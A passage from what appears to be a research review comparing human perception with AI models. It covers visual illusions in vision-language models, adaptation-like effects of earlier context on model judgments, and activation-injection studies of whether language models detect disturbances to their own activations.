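
The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. The researchers interpret the gain as a visual ability that memory had suppressed. But a model that merely switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would show the same pattern, so the instruction may have shifted GPT-5's criterion without improving its sensitivity.

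The ten alteration strengths do not give a usable threshold. GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures without inducers fell from about 70 to 25 percent as the alteration grew stronger, even though a larger difference should be easier to see.

Other evidence suggests that the models' errors have more than one cause. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) examined answers from o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model, and found that most errors began with a misread visual detail. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave a model tools for drawing lines and cropping pictures. The model could locate features to the pixel and still reason wrongly from its own markings.

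### Results from late 2026

Scores on illusion tests have risen, at least when models are given help. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 90.48 percent on a competition's 630 images with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers edited the images to weaken the misleading context, told the model how to compare the parts, and took a majority vote over five answers. The score therefore measures the whole procedure, not how well the model sees an unedited illusion.

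*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* used unedited images and newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. It included 25 illusions, drawn afresh in 300 pictures. Each appeared in its normal form, with the inducers reversed, and with the inducers removed. For illusions that compare two sides, the study counted only answers that named a side and computed

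D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

n_illusion is the number of answers naming the side that looks larger, longer or lighter to people, and n_other is the number naming the opposite side. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side, so a model that always answers "top" has a D of 0.5.

When told that the two sides were equal and then asked which looked larger, Sonnet had an average D of 0.85 with reasoning (95 percent interval 0.74 to 0.96). Haiku's was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.55 without. Sonnet's answers followed the inducers perfectly in the Müller-Lyer figure but showed no consistent direction in three other classic figures. In another condition, the prompt falsely stated that the opposite side was larger. Sonnet's answers usually agreed with this claim for drawings without inducers but contradicted it for the illusions.

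Some of the answers still came from recognizing the illusion. The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs that seem to form the corners of a triangle. When the notches faced outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one at least 90 percent of the time. They also reported movement or shimmer in two motion illusions that had been altered so that they should look still. Overall, Sonnet with reasoning showed an effect of the inducers in 16 of the 25 illusions.

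These 16 effects show that Sonnet's answers depend on the details of the drawing, so it isn't simply recognizing a famous figure. They don't show that its encoder distorts length or brightness, because Sonnet could, for example, detect which way the arrowheads point and apply the textbook rule about which line looks longer.

The two models' correct answers to questions about physical facts don't settle the matter either, because the true answer for the illusions was "same", which is also the textbook answer. Except for Haiku without reasoning, the models detected real differences of 10 percent very well, but those differences appeared only in drawings without inducers. GPT-5's results show that a model can detect a difference in drawings without inducers and miss it when inducers are present.

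An experimenter could combine the arrowheads with real differences in length to measure a point of subjective equality, the difference at which the two lines seem equal. Suppose the arrowheads make the top line look longer, and the experimenter shortens that line in small steps. If the model's representation of length is distorted, the lines should seem equal at some modest difference, and weaker arrowheads should reduce that difference. A model that only applies the rule that such arrowheads make a line look longer might still give that answer at differences well beyond the point where people would disagree.

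### An illusion signal inside image generators

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for illusions in the activations of image generators rather than language models. A denoising model learns to remove random noise from pictures and can create a new picture by starting from pure noise. Because it does not answer questions, it cannot repeat what people say about an illusion.

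The experiment used 35 colour illusions from the 2023 benchmark and compared a model's activations for two regions that had the same colour but looked different to people. In the main model, the two activations differed most near the middle of the network. At the layers chosen in advance, the difference was two to four times as large as in matched pictures without the misleading surroundings. All six denoising models had stronger peak effects than three networks trained to classify images.

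For grey illusions, activations at the best layers correlated with the predictions of FLODOG, a model of human brightness perception (rank correlations of .78 and .70). Across the colour illusions, which FLODOG does not cover, the correlation was about zero. The signal also grew almost perfectly in step with the strength of two size illusions. This relationship was nearly as strong in untrained networks (about .95), but its direction varied between random starting points. The direction may therefore depend on training, but the steady growth alone is not evidence of a learned illusion.

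Ranka and Chopra next silenced 140 channels that responded to the illusions. The signal in a later layer fell by 43.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent when they silenced random sets of channels. However, they had chosen the 140 channels using the same 35 pictures, and on held-out pictures the median reduction was 21.8 percent. The channels therefore affect the internal signal, but probably by less than 43.8 percent.

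The signal had no measurable effect on the finished picture, so a test of the output alone would have missed it. The researchers inserted activations from an illusion while a model was reconstructing the version without it, and the pixels did not measurably shift in any of the four models tested. This makes sense because training rewards a denoising model for restoring the true pixels and penalises it for drawing a grey patch as it would look to a person.

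The finding may not extend to vision-language models. Many image encoders learn by matching pictures to captions instead of removing noise, and the classifiers in this experiment showed weaker effects. But an experimenter could run a similar test on an open vision-language model by training a probe for brightness on plain grey squares, then applying it to two identical squares in a checker-shadow picture. If the probe gave different values, the experimenter could make the encoder's vectors for the two squares match along the brightness direction and check whether the language model's answer still described one square as looking darker.

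## Does earlier input shift later responses, as sensory adaptation does?

After looking at a happy face for a long time, people see a neutral face as slightly angry, but after only a glimpse of the happy face, they see the next face as happier than it is. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025) describes both effects. A language model's answers also depend on earlier text, but this isn't necessarily adaptation, because training rewards a model for using earlier text. To tell whether it is adaptation, researchers need to know which way the answers shift, how the shift grows with exposure and whether it wears off.

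### Three effects of earlier exposure

To measure adaptation, an experimenter first finds a person's baseline point of subjective equality. The person then studies one stimulus, the adaptor, and repeats the test. The difference between the two points is the size of the aftereffect, and later tests show how fast it fades.

Suppose a set of photographs runs from an angry face (0) to a happy one (100), and someone normally judges photograph 50 to be neutral. After long exposure to the happy face (the adaptor), photograph 50 looks angry, and the person picks 56 as neutral. This is repulsion. The photograph being judged looks less like the adaptor, so the neutral point moves towards the adaptor. After a brief glimpse of the happy face, photograph 50 looks happy, and the neutral point drops to 46. This is attraction, which psychologists call priming in experiments like this one. When each judgment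 in a series is drawn towards the stimulus just before it, rather than towards the average of the whole series, they call it serial dependence.

Repetition can also weaken a response. A neuron might fire 40 times a second when a face first appears and 25 times a second on its tenth appearance. Uneven weakening across neurons produces repulsion, as in the usual explanation of the tilt aftereffect. But a weaker response isn't enough to show an aftereffect, because if the responses of the neurons for happy and angry faces all weaken by the same proportion, the neutral point doesn't move.

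One theory explains both attraction and repulsion with a single network. A brief input pushes the network towards a familiar state, such as "happy", and makes that state easier to reach again. A sustained input tires the neurons that maintain the state, which pushes the network away from that state.

### Repeating a word up to 30 times

People who repeat a word many times often feel that it loses its meaning, an effect called semantic satiation. Partly inspired by this effect, *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) began prompts with 1 to 30 copies of a noun and measured the probability that a model would produce the noun again. In one version, the model predicted the word directly after the copies. In the other, the copies were followed by the opening of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and the model predicted the word after that.

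When it was measured directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20. Wang ran this version on only three models. The version with a new sentence covered 13 models of up to 14 billion parameters, each tested on 182 to 258 nouns. In that version, the probability typically rose and then fell as copies were added. In Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22 percent after 3 copies and 6.5 percent after 30.

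For each noun, Wang calculated how far the probability had fallen from its peak by the thirtieth copy. The average fall ranged from 14 to 73 percent across the 13 models, and 42 further tests in Spanish, Chinese, German and French also showed falls. But this measure can never be negative, because the thirtieth copy is included when finding the peak, so any unevenness in a curve counts as a fall. The larger values are still informative, because the measure can be near zero, as it was for a tiny two-layer BERT model (0.1 percent).

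The curves averaged over all nouns are a stricter test. With the opening quoted above, 12 of the 13 average curves turned downwards before 30 copies, while SmolLM2-1.7B's was still rising at that point. The other openings gave less consistent results. Qwen2.5-7B's average curve turned downwards with only one of the five openings.

To find out what in the prompt mattered, Wang tested four models with other material in place of the 30 copies. The table gives the noun's average probability, in percent, after the new sentence opening.

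| Start of the prompt | ModernBERT-large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 26.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 copies of the noun | 29.4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 random nouns | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 words with related meanings | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 copies of "table" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wang concludes that the effect comes from repeating the exact word, not from prompt length or repetition in general. The table supports this for the rise in probability, but less so for the fall, because the last four conditions omit the noun altogether, and a model is unlikely to predict a noun that has not appeared in its input.

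A smaller pilot is more relevant to the fall. The prompt first gave the noun as the answer to a question, so the noun was always present, and then added up to 30 more words. When those words were copies of the noun, its probability fell by 6 to 14 percent from the peak in three of four models. When they were random nouns or copies of "table", the rise and fall did not appear. So extra length alone doesn't seem to explain the fall, though the effect was much smaller than in the main experiment.

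The new sentence might also have led the models to expect a new word. Wang tested this with openings that clearly call for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is". The fall remained in all four models, and in OLMo-2-7B it was largest with these openings.

Attention to each copy of the noun decreased as the number of copies grew, but total attention to the copies increased in the three models that predict text from left to right. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total grew from 11 percent of the last layer's attention at 3 copies to 47 percent at 30, even as the noun became less likely. ModernBERT-large, which fills in missing words as BERT does, showed only a small increase. These measurements cover ten nouns per model, and Wang did not alter the attention to see whether the predictions changed.

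After 30 copies, the noun was still far more likely than with no copies, so repetition still had an attractive effect, though a weaker one than at the peak. The results therefore do not show repulsion, and Wang does not claim that the models tire as people might.

### Thousands of repetitions

Much longer repetition causes a different failure. Some models asked to repeat a word indefinitely eventually switch to unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this to the attention sink, the first token of a text, which receives a large share of a model's attention whatever its meaning. Attention heads can direct their attention to the sink when they have nothing useful to copy.

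In Llama-2-7B, the sink forms in three steps. Heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which makes its activations distinctive. A neuron in the next layer responds to this difference by adding very large values to the token's activations. Heads in later layers then attend strongly to the first token.

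A long run of one word makes a language model treat the copies as first tokens, so they attract attention that would normally go elsewhere. An attention head retrieves the same information from every copy, so only the text before the run distinguishes a copy from the same word standing alone at the start of a text. The influence of that earlier text shrinks as the run grows. If a head spread its attention equally, ten earlier tokens would receive 25 percent of it after 30 copies but only 1 percent after 990. Yona and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from the word standing alone.

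To test this account, the researchers set the neurons responsible to zero, which shrank the activations of both the first token and the repeated words. They found similar neurons in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral, although the way the first layer marks the token was specific to Llama-2. Some words, such as "dust", never became sinks however often they occurred.

The activations for the repeated word grow larger, which is almost the opposite of neural fatigue. This growth probably doesn't explain Wang's results, because the four models needed between 450 and 4,000 copies to form an attention sink, and Wang used at most 30. Wang mentions attention sinks as one possible cause but did not test for them.

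### Contrast between successive judgments

Adaptation experiments require a judgment on a new stimulus, and Wang's did not. Studies in which models grade or screen items come closer to this design. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models rate from 0 to 3 how well passages answered a search query. Each batch began with four or eight passages that human assessors had rated either all 3 or all 0. The passages that followed, which the assessors had rated 2, were the same in both cases.

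GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-2-13B generally rated the later passages lower when they followed highly relevant ones. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o rated the same passages 0.88 on average after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. This contrast effect, which human assessors also show, is the equivalent in judgments of repulsion in perception. Llama-2-70B showed it in the shortest batches, but the effect slightly reversed in the longest. Chen and colleagues had no batch with a neutral beginning, so they could not tell whether good passages lowered the later ratings or bad ones raised them.

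The model also had to rate the earlier passages, so both the passages and the scores it had just given them could have affected its later ratings. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated these influences. Their models decided refund and insurance requests under written rules, with three past cases in the prompt. The researchers varied the facts of the past cases independently of the recorded decisions, and chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

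DeepSeek's decisions on new requests shifted toward the decisions recorded for three earlier cases. On 65 requests, changing all three from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 42 percentage points. The facts of the earlier cases had the opposite effect. When the prompt left out the decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, perhaps because a request that slightly exceeds a time limit looks worse next to three that meet it. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects.

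A strong past case lowered the approval rate by about the same amount for requests that human annotators would approve (25 points) as for those they would deny (23 points), though both estimates are imprecise. This suggests that the drop is not just a correction for real weaknesses that the past case revealed in the requests.

The attraction also depends more on similarity than the contrast does. In a separate run, DeepSeek received past cases that closely resembled either the request itself or a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the cases resembled the request itself and by 9 points when they resembled the other request. The contrast from the facts was still 22 points with the less similar cases. The attraction could therefore come largely from copying the decision in a matching case, while the contrast seems to need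 only a comparable case.

### Histories of "yes" and "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested longer histories in 12 models. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, of which 90, 50 or 10 percent were "no". The history changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3 percent of comparisons, though some of these changes may come from random sampling. Judgments shifted about twice as much on items where the model's answers had varied without any history as on items where it had always given the same answer.

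Temkit's summary describes the overall effect as a shift towards "no", but the paper's scores imply a shift towards "yes". Each score is the change in the probability of a target answer. After mostly "no" or evenly mixed histories, the target was "no" and the scores were negative, so "no" became less common, by 11 and 10 points respectively. After mostly "yes" histories, "yes" became more common by 5 points. The examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" in all ten fresh conversations and accepted it in all ten that followed mostly "no" judgments.

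On this reading, any history of judgments made the models more lenient, and a history of rejections made them most lenient. The extra leniency after rejections looks like contrast, because the rejected items were clearly bad and a borderline item could seem better by comparison, as with Chen and colleagues' passages. Temkit did not vary the items and the answers separately, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier answers had the opposite effect.

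The effect didn't build up like adaptation or fade like serial dependence. On average, 50 earlier judgments had no more effect than 5. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception, since its answer probabilities on code kept shifting as the number of judgments rose from 5 to 50. Temkit also tested position in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B by placing five mostly "no" judgments at the start or end of a mixed history, or spreading them throughout. Position made no measurable difference, although a fading effect should be strongest when those judgments come last.

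### The effect of a single answer

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides the cleanest test of how a model's own answer affects its next one, covering 22 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question such as "Is chess a sport?", a "yes" or "no" written as if the model had answered, and a second question about chess. The two versions of each prompt differed only in this answer, a single token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the first.

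Changing the first answer altered the probability of "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B. A first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for every pair of questions in Qwen3-0.6B, as simple copying would, but for only 12 percent of pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When a first "yes" makes a second less likely, the cause may be consistency rather than perceptual repulsion, because someone who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby.

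Armstrong compared the activations at the first answer when it was "yes" with those when it was "no". The difference pointed in a similar direction for many questions, so Armstrong averaged it across questions to get one direction per model, then removed that direction from a band of layers. This left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model, whereas removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75 percent.

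The intervention had side effects linked to the attention sink. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the direction at every token raised perplexity on ordinary text to about 15 times its original level. Leaving the first token untouched reduced the increase to 10 percent and still eliminated the carry-over. In two small Qwen3 models, however, removing the direction changed more than a third of the answers to questions asked alone, even when the first token was left untouched. The direction therefore seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no, as well as information about an earlier answer.

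Whether the first answer attracted or repelled the second depended mostly on how the model used this direction when it reached the second question. Post-training changed this use in all three pairs of base and post-trained models, increasing the share of questions for which a push towards "yes" along the direction made "yes" less likely. In Mistral-7B, the share rose from 0 to 49 percent. Attraction also depended on the instructions, occurring in 12 percent of question pairs when Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was told to answer as a survey respondent and in 81 percent when it was told to act as a helpful assistant. A shift measured with one prompt may therefore not be a stable property of the model.

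### Serial dependence in a vision network

In people, serial dependence may be a useful response to noise. Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) tested this idea in *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* by training small networks to restore clean video frames from noisy ones. Each network carried a memory from one frame to the next, but the training included no explicit instruction to use earlier frames and no reward for consistency with them.

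The researchers then showed the networks striped patches at various angles and estimated the angle of each restored patch. Networks trained on noisy video shifted each patch's angle towards that of the previous patch. In the paper's illustration, a patch at 5 degrees that follows one at 0 degrees is restored at 4 degrees. The peak shift grew from 0.51 degrees with the least training noise to 2.90 degrees with the most. Without training noise, it was 0.03 degrees, indistinguishable from zero.

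Successive video frames usually show nearly the same scene, so an earlier frame can serve as a second cue to the current one. This cue is useful when the current frame is noisy but unnecessary when it is clean.

At an intermediate noise level, the responses of 100 networks shifted by an average of 1.81 degrees towards the previous patch, 0.41 towards the patch two back and 0.18 towards the patch three back. In a public dataset of 20 people, the figures were 1.75, 0.25 and 0.16. Since the size of the effect depends on the training noise, the close match for the previous patch could be partly luck. The steady decline is more informative, although the effect declined more slowly in the researchers' own human data.

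Language models receive their tokens without this kind of noise, so they lack this reason for attraction. They have another, because words and topics tend to recur in text. Attraction in a language model therefore need not have the same cause as attraction in vision. But the experiment suggests corrupting the training text of small language models to see whether attraction between successive judgments increases.

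### What a full adaptation experiment would need

No published study appears to have run the full procedure (baseline, exposure, test and recovery) on a language model. Wang varied exposure but had no graded test stimulus. Chen and colleagues used new test items but had no neutral baseline. Temkit had a baseline and several lengths of exposure but did not measure recovery.

A complete experiment could use hotel reviews made of ten statements, zero to ten of them favourable. The model would say whether each review was positive or negative overall, and the experimenter would find the number of favourable statements at which it gave each answer half the time. Suppose that number is five. The model would then repeat the test after reading 20 glowing reviews, 20 scathing ones or 20 mixed ones of the same length. The shift would be repulsion if, after the glowing reviews, a review needed six favourable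 statements to be called positive half the time, and attraction if it needed only four.

One test of adaptation would have a model read 20 glowing hotel reviews and then judge whether later reviews are positive. The model should not judge the first 20, because its own answers can shift later ones. Reversing the question in half the trials would control for a preference for one answer word. Even then, the glowing reviews might raise the model's standard for calling anything positive. Testing restaurant reviews as well would help identify such a general change, which should affect both kinds of review, while a more selective mechanism might affect only hotel reviews. Varying the number of earlier reviews would show whether the effect grows with exposure.

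Testing recovery requires a different design than it does with people, because no time passes for a model between tokens. The experimenter could put 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of unrelated text between the glowing reviews and the test. A control prompt would place the same text before the glowing reviews, so that the total length stayed the same and only the distance from the reviews to the test changed.

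With an open model, the experimenter could also find out where the shift arises. A probe trained on reviews presented alone could measure how favourably the activations represent the test review before the model reaches the question. If the glowing reviews lowered that value, they would have changed how the model represents the test review, which is the closest equivalent to a perceptual aftereffect. The experimenter could then replace the test review's activations with those from a run that began with the mixed reviews. If the shift in the answers disappeared, the shift must have depended on the altered representation. If it remained, the earlier reviews must have affected the answer by another route, such as the readout.

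## Can a model detect a disturbance in its own activations?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a text or a picture and then tried to infer what happened inside the model. They can also change the activations directly and ask the model whether it detected the change. They then know the exact strength, layer and position of the stimulus. But the model's response is harder to interpret, because changing the activations can alter its answer to any question, even one unrelated to the change.

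### Stable regions

A disturbance that dies out before the last layers cannot affect the answer, so it helps to know how models react to small changes in general. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this in open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Just after the first layer, they replaced the activations at the last word with a mixture of the two:

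A + m(B − A)

A and B are the activations from the two prompts, and m runs from 0 to 1. As m increased, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions. In untrained models, the output changed almost linearly with m. The jump developed during training and was steeper in larger models.

The curve looks like a psychometric function with a threshold in the middle, but it shows how the output changes, not whether the model can report anything. It also follows a path between two activations from real text, whereas an artificial disturbance can push activations in directions that text never does. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

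### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to report such changes. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the result to the residual stream at one layer:

v = a(bread) − a(average)

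h′ = h + s·v

Here h is the original residual stream vector, h′ the altered one and s the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer.

A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model injected with the bread vector may start writing about bread and then infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials (about 10 of 50) at the best layer and strength. Choosing the best of many combinations of layer and strength tends to overstate the success rate. Without an injection, the released models made no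 false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections at later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without detecting an injected thought. Of the four strengths tested (1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked best. An ordinary psychometric function levels off when the stimulus is strong, but here a strong stimulus also disrupts the observer. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 of 100.

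The 20 percent figure leaves out trials in which the model noticed something but named the wrong concept, so it is not a hit rate in the usual sense. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

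### Does injection make models say "yes" to anything?

An injected vector might make a model report a thought only by weakening its tendency to say "no". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer "yes" more often. He also considered that a model might claim to detect a thought because the claim lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was similar, at 18 percent.

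Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used the same kind of control on Llama-3.1-8B and got a different result. They injected concepts into the tokens of one sentence and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Without an injection, the score for "no" was 3.96 higher. The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the difference towards "yes" by 3.19 on a question about an injected thought and by 3.22 on an unrelated factual question. Across all 40 combinations, the shifts on the two questions correlated at .999.

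The first of those shifts would have looked like excellent detection without the control. Hahami and colleagues counted any rise above the model's baseline as a detection, which gave an accuracy of 97.3 percent, even though the model would still have answered "no" on average. The rise towards "yes" came mainly from injections in the earliest layers. From layer 8 onwards, injections slightly favoured "no" on average, again for both kinds of question. The result therefore doesn't show that a push towards "yes" explains Claude's reports, because the injections that worked best in Claude were in much later layers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a July 2026 paper by three of the same researchers (Hahami, Sinha and Jain), gives the same correlation for the same model, layers and strengths, so it is not an independent replication.

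Llama did much better when the question did not involve "yes" or "no". In one test, it had to pick which of ten sentences contained the injection. It was right 88 percent of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 10 percent by chance. In another, it had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection. At layer 3, it was right 83 percent of the time for strengths of 7 and 3, and 73 percent for 6 and 2. Weber's law predicts better performance on the second pair, because its ratio is larger. In both tests, performance fell to chance for injections in later layers.

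A general tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain these choices, but they could arise because the injection draws the model's attention to the injected sentence. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer just after the injection increased their attention most to that sentence. A model might therefore name it whatever the question was. Hahami and colleagues report no test with a different question about the same sentences. However, an odd word in the text does not seem to be enough to draw a model's answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models had to find an injected concept among ten tokens, and their accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it.

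### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 percent and 6 percent.

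Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls than factual questions. They kept the story about injected thoughts but asked whether another model had received one, whether the model now felt as though it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, although it had shown little bias on the factual questions. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel hands in 29 percent of trials and said "yes" to the cow question in 16 percent. It still said "yes" more often to the original question at such layers, and they base their case for detection on this difference.

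Even when the models detected an injection, they usually could not name the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual without access to its content, and name the right concept only when the injection pushes them towards that word. To test this, the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen named the concept correctly much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in Qwen's answers than wrong ones, as one would expect if the push took time to overcome a default such as "apple".

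Vision-language models show a similar split between detecting an injection and naming the concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61 percent of trials with a concept injection, 9 percent with a random injection and none without an injection. It named the concept in only 3.3 percent of trials, compared with 8.7 percent when the researchers injected the concept without asking about injected thoughts.

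### Asking after the injection has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector for one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from its own wording. Because the vector was no longer acting on the activations when the model answered, any detection had to depend on traces at the earlier token positions.

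At first, the average probability of "yes" was almost the same without an injection (0.2 percent) as with one (0.3 percent). After the researchers added a text arguing that language models can access their earlier states, the probabilities rose to 0.8 and 39.9 percent. If we treat these as false-alarm and hit rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the text increased sensitivity as well as lowering the criterion.

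The effect varied widely with the prompt and the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same text reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Asking Qwen whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well even without the text. However, a model could answer that question from the concept's effect alone, without detecting that it had been injected.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues divided their control questions into four kinds. Questions with a clear answer, either yes or no, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8 points. Questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points and, with some prompts, by more than the question about injection. A moderate push towards "yes" may not be enough to move a firm "no", so a question that the model firmly answers "no"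 is a weak control. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect.

When the researchers converted each layer's activations into next-token probabilities, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent shortly before the end of the model, then fell in the final layers. The late layers also contained information about which concept had been injected. With the best of 24 prompts, the researchers recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits from the model's ranking of nine options, but they never identified "cats" or "bread". Both groups accept that this does not contradict Lederman and Mahowald's claim. An injected concept can leave a trace in the activations without the model recognising that it was injected.

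### A circuit that suppresses "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the computation behind such reports in Gemma3-27B. Lindsey co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of the Anthropic study. Gemma reported an injection in about 39 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues tested whether a vector triggers detection only because it points towards "yes", in which case its opposite should push towards "no". They injected the difference between two concepts in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23 percent of cases for pairs of concepts that Gemma detected relatively often, and in 3 percent for pairs that it rarely detected. A single "yes" direction cannot explain the cases in which both worked.

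The researchers traced detection to two groups of features in the feed-forward blocks. "Gate" features, in later layers, are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". "Evidence carriers", most of them soon after the injected layer, respond more strongly as the injection grows, and they suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress the same gates. When the researchers kept the injection but returned the leading gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25 percent of trials.

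These interventions show that the gates affect the report, but not that the gates are specific to questions about injected thoughts. Many of them also respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so suppressing them might make "yes" more likely for other uncertain questions too.

Removing the direction in the activations that leads Gemma to refuse requests had an even larger effect. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Macar and colleagues conclude that testing with ordinary prompts underestimates what the model can detect. But a change in criterion alone would also produce these figures. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8, and an observer with that sensitivity and a hit rate of 10.8 percent would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, too low to distinguish from zero in most experiments.

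### Locating a disturbance that has no meaning

Concept vectors push the model towards particular words, a problem that no control question fully removes. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, avoided it by using disturbances with no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, they tested eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters.

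Dropout sets each number in an activation vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p. At a rate of .5, about half the numbers become zero and the rest double, so the average stays the same. Gaussian noise adds to each number a random value drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The researchers applied one or the other to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at every layer, for every token of a target sentence. They took the model's most likely next token as its response and ran at least 1,000 trials for each point on their curves.

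In the main task, the model received two sentences, with its activations disturbed on one of them, and had to say which. With no disturbance, most models were at chance. As the disturbance grew stronger, all eight models reached around 80 percent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 percent. Removing the warning that a disturbance would occur made little difference. Most models still reached 90 percent when the sentences were only three tokens long.

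A bias towards choosing the disturbed sentence could produce the same result, as in the ten-sentence test on Llama. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked a comprehension question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer in half the trials, so a model that always chose it would score 50 percent. All the models answered every question correctly until the disturbance became quite strong.

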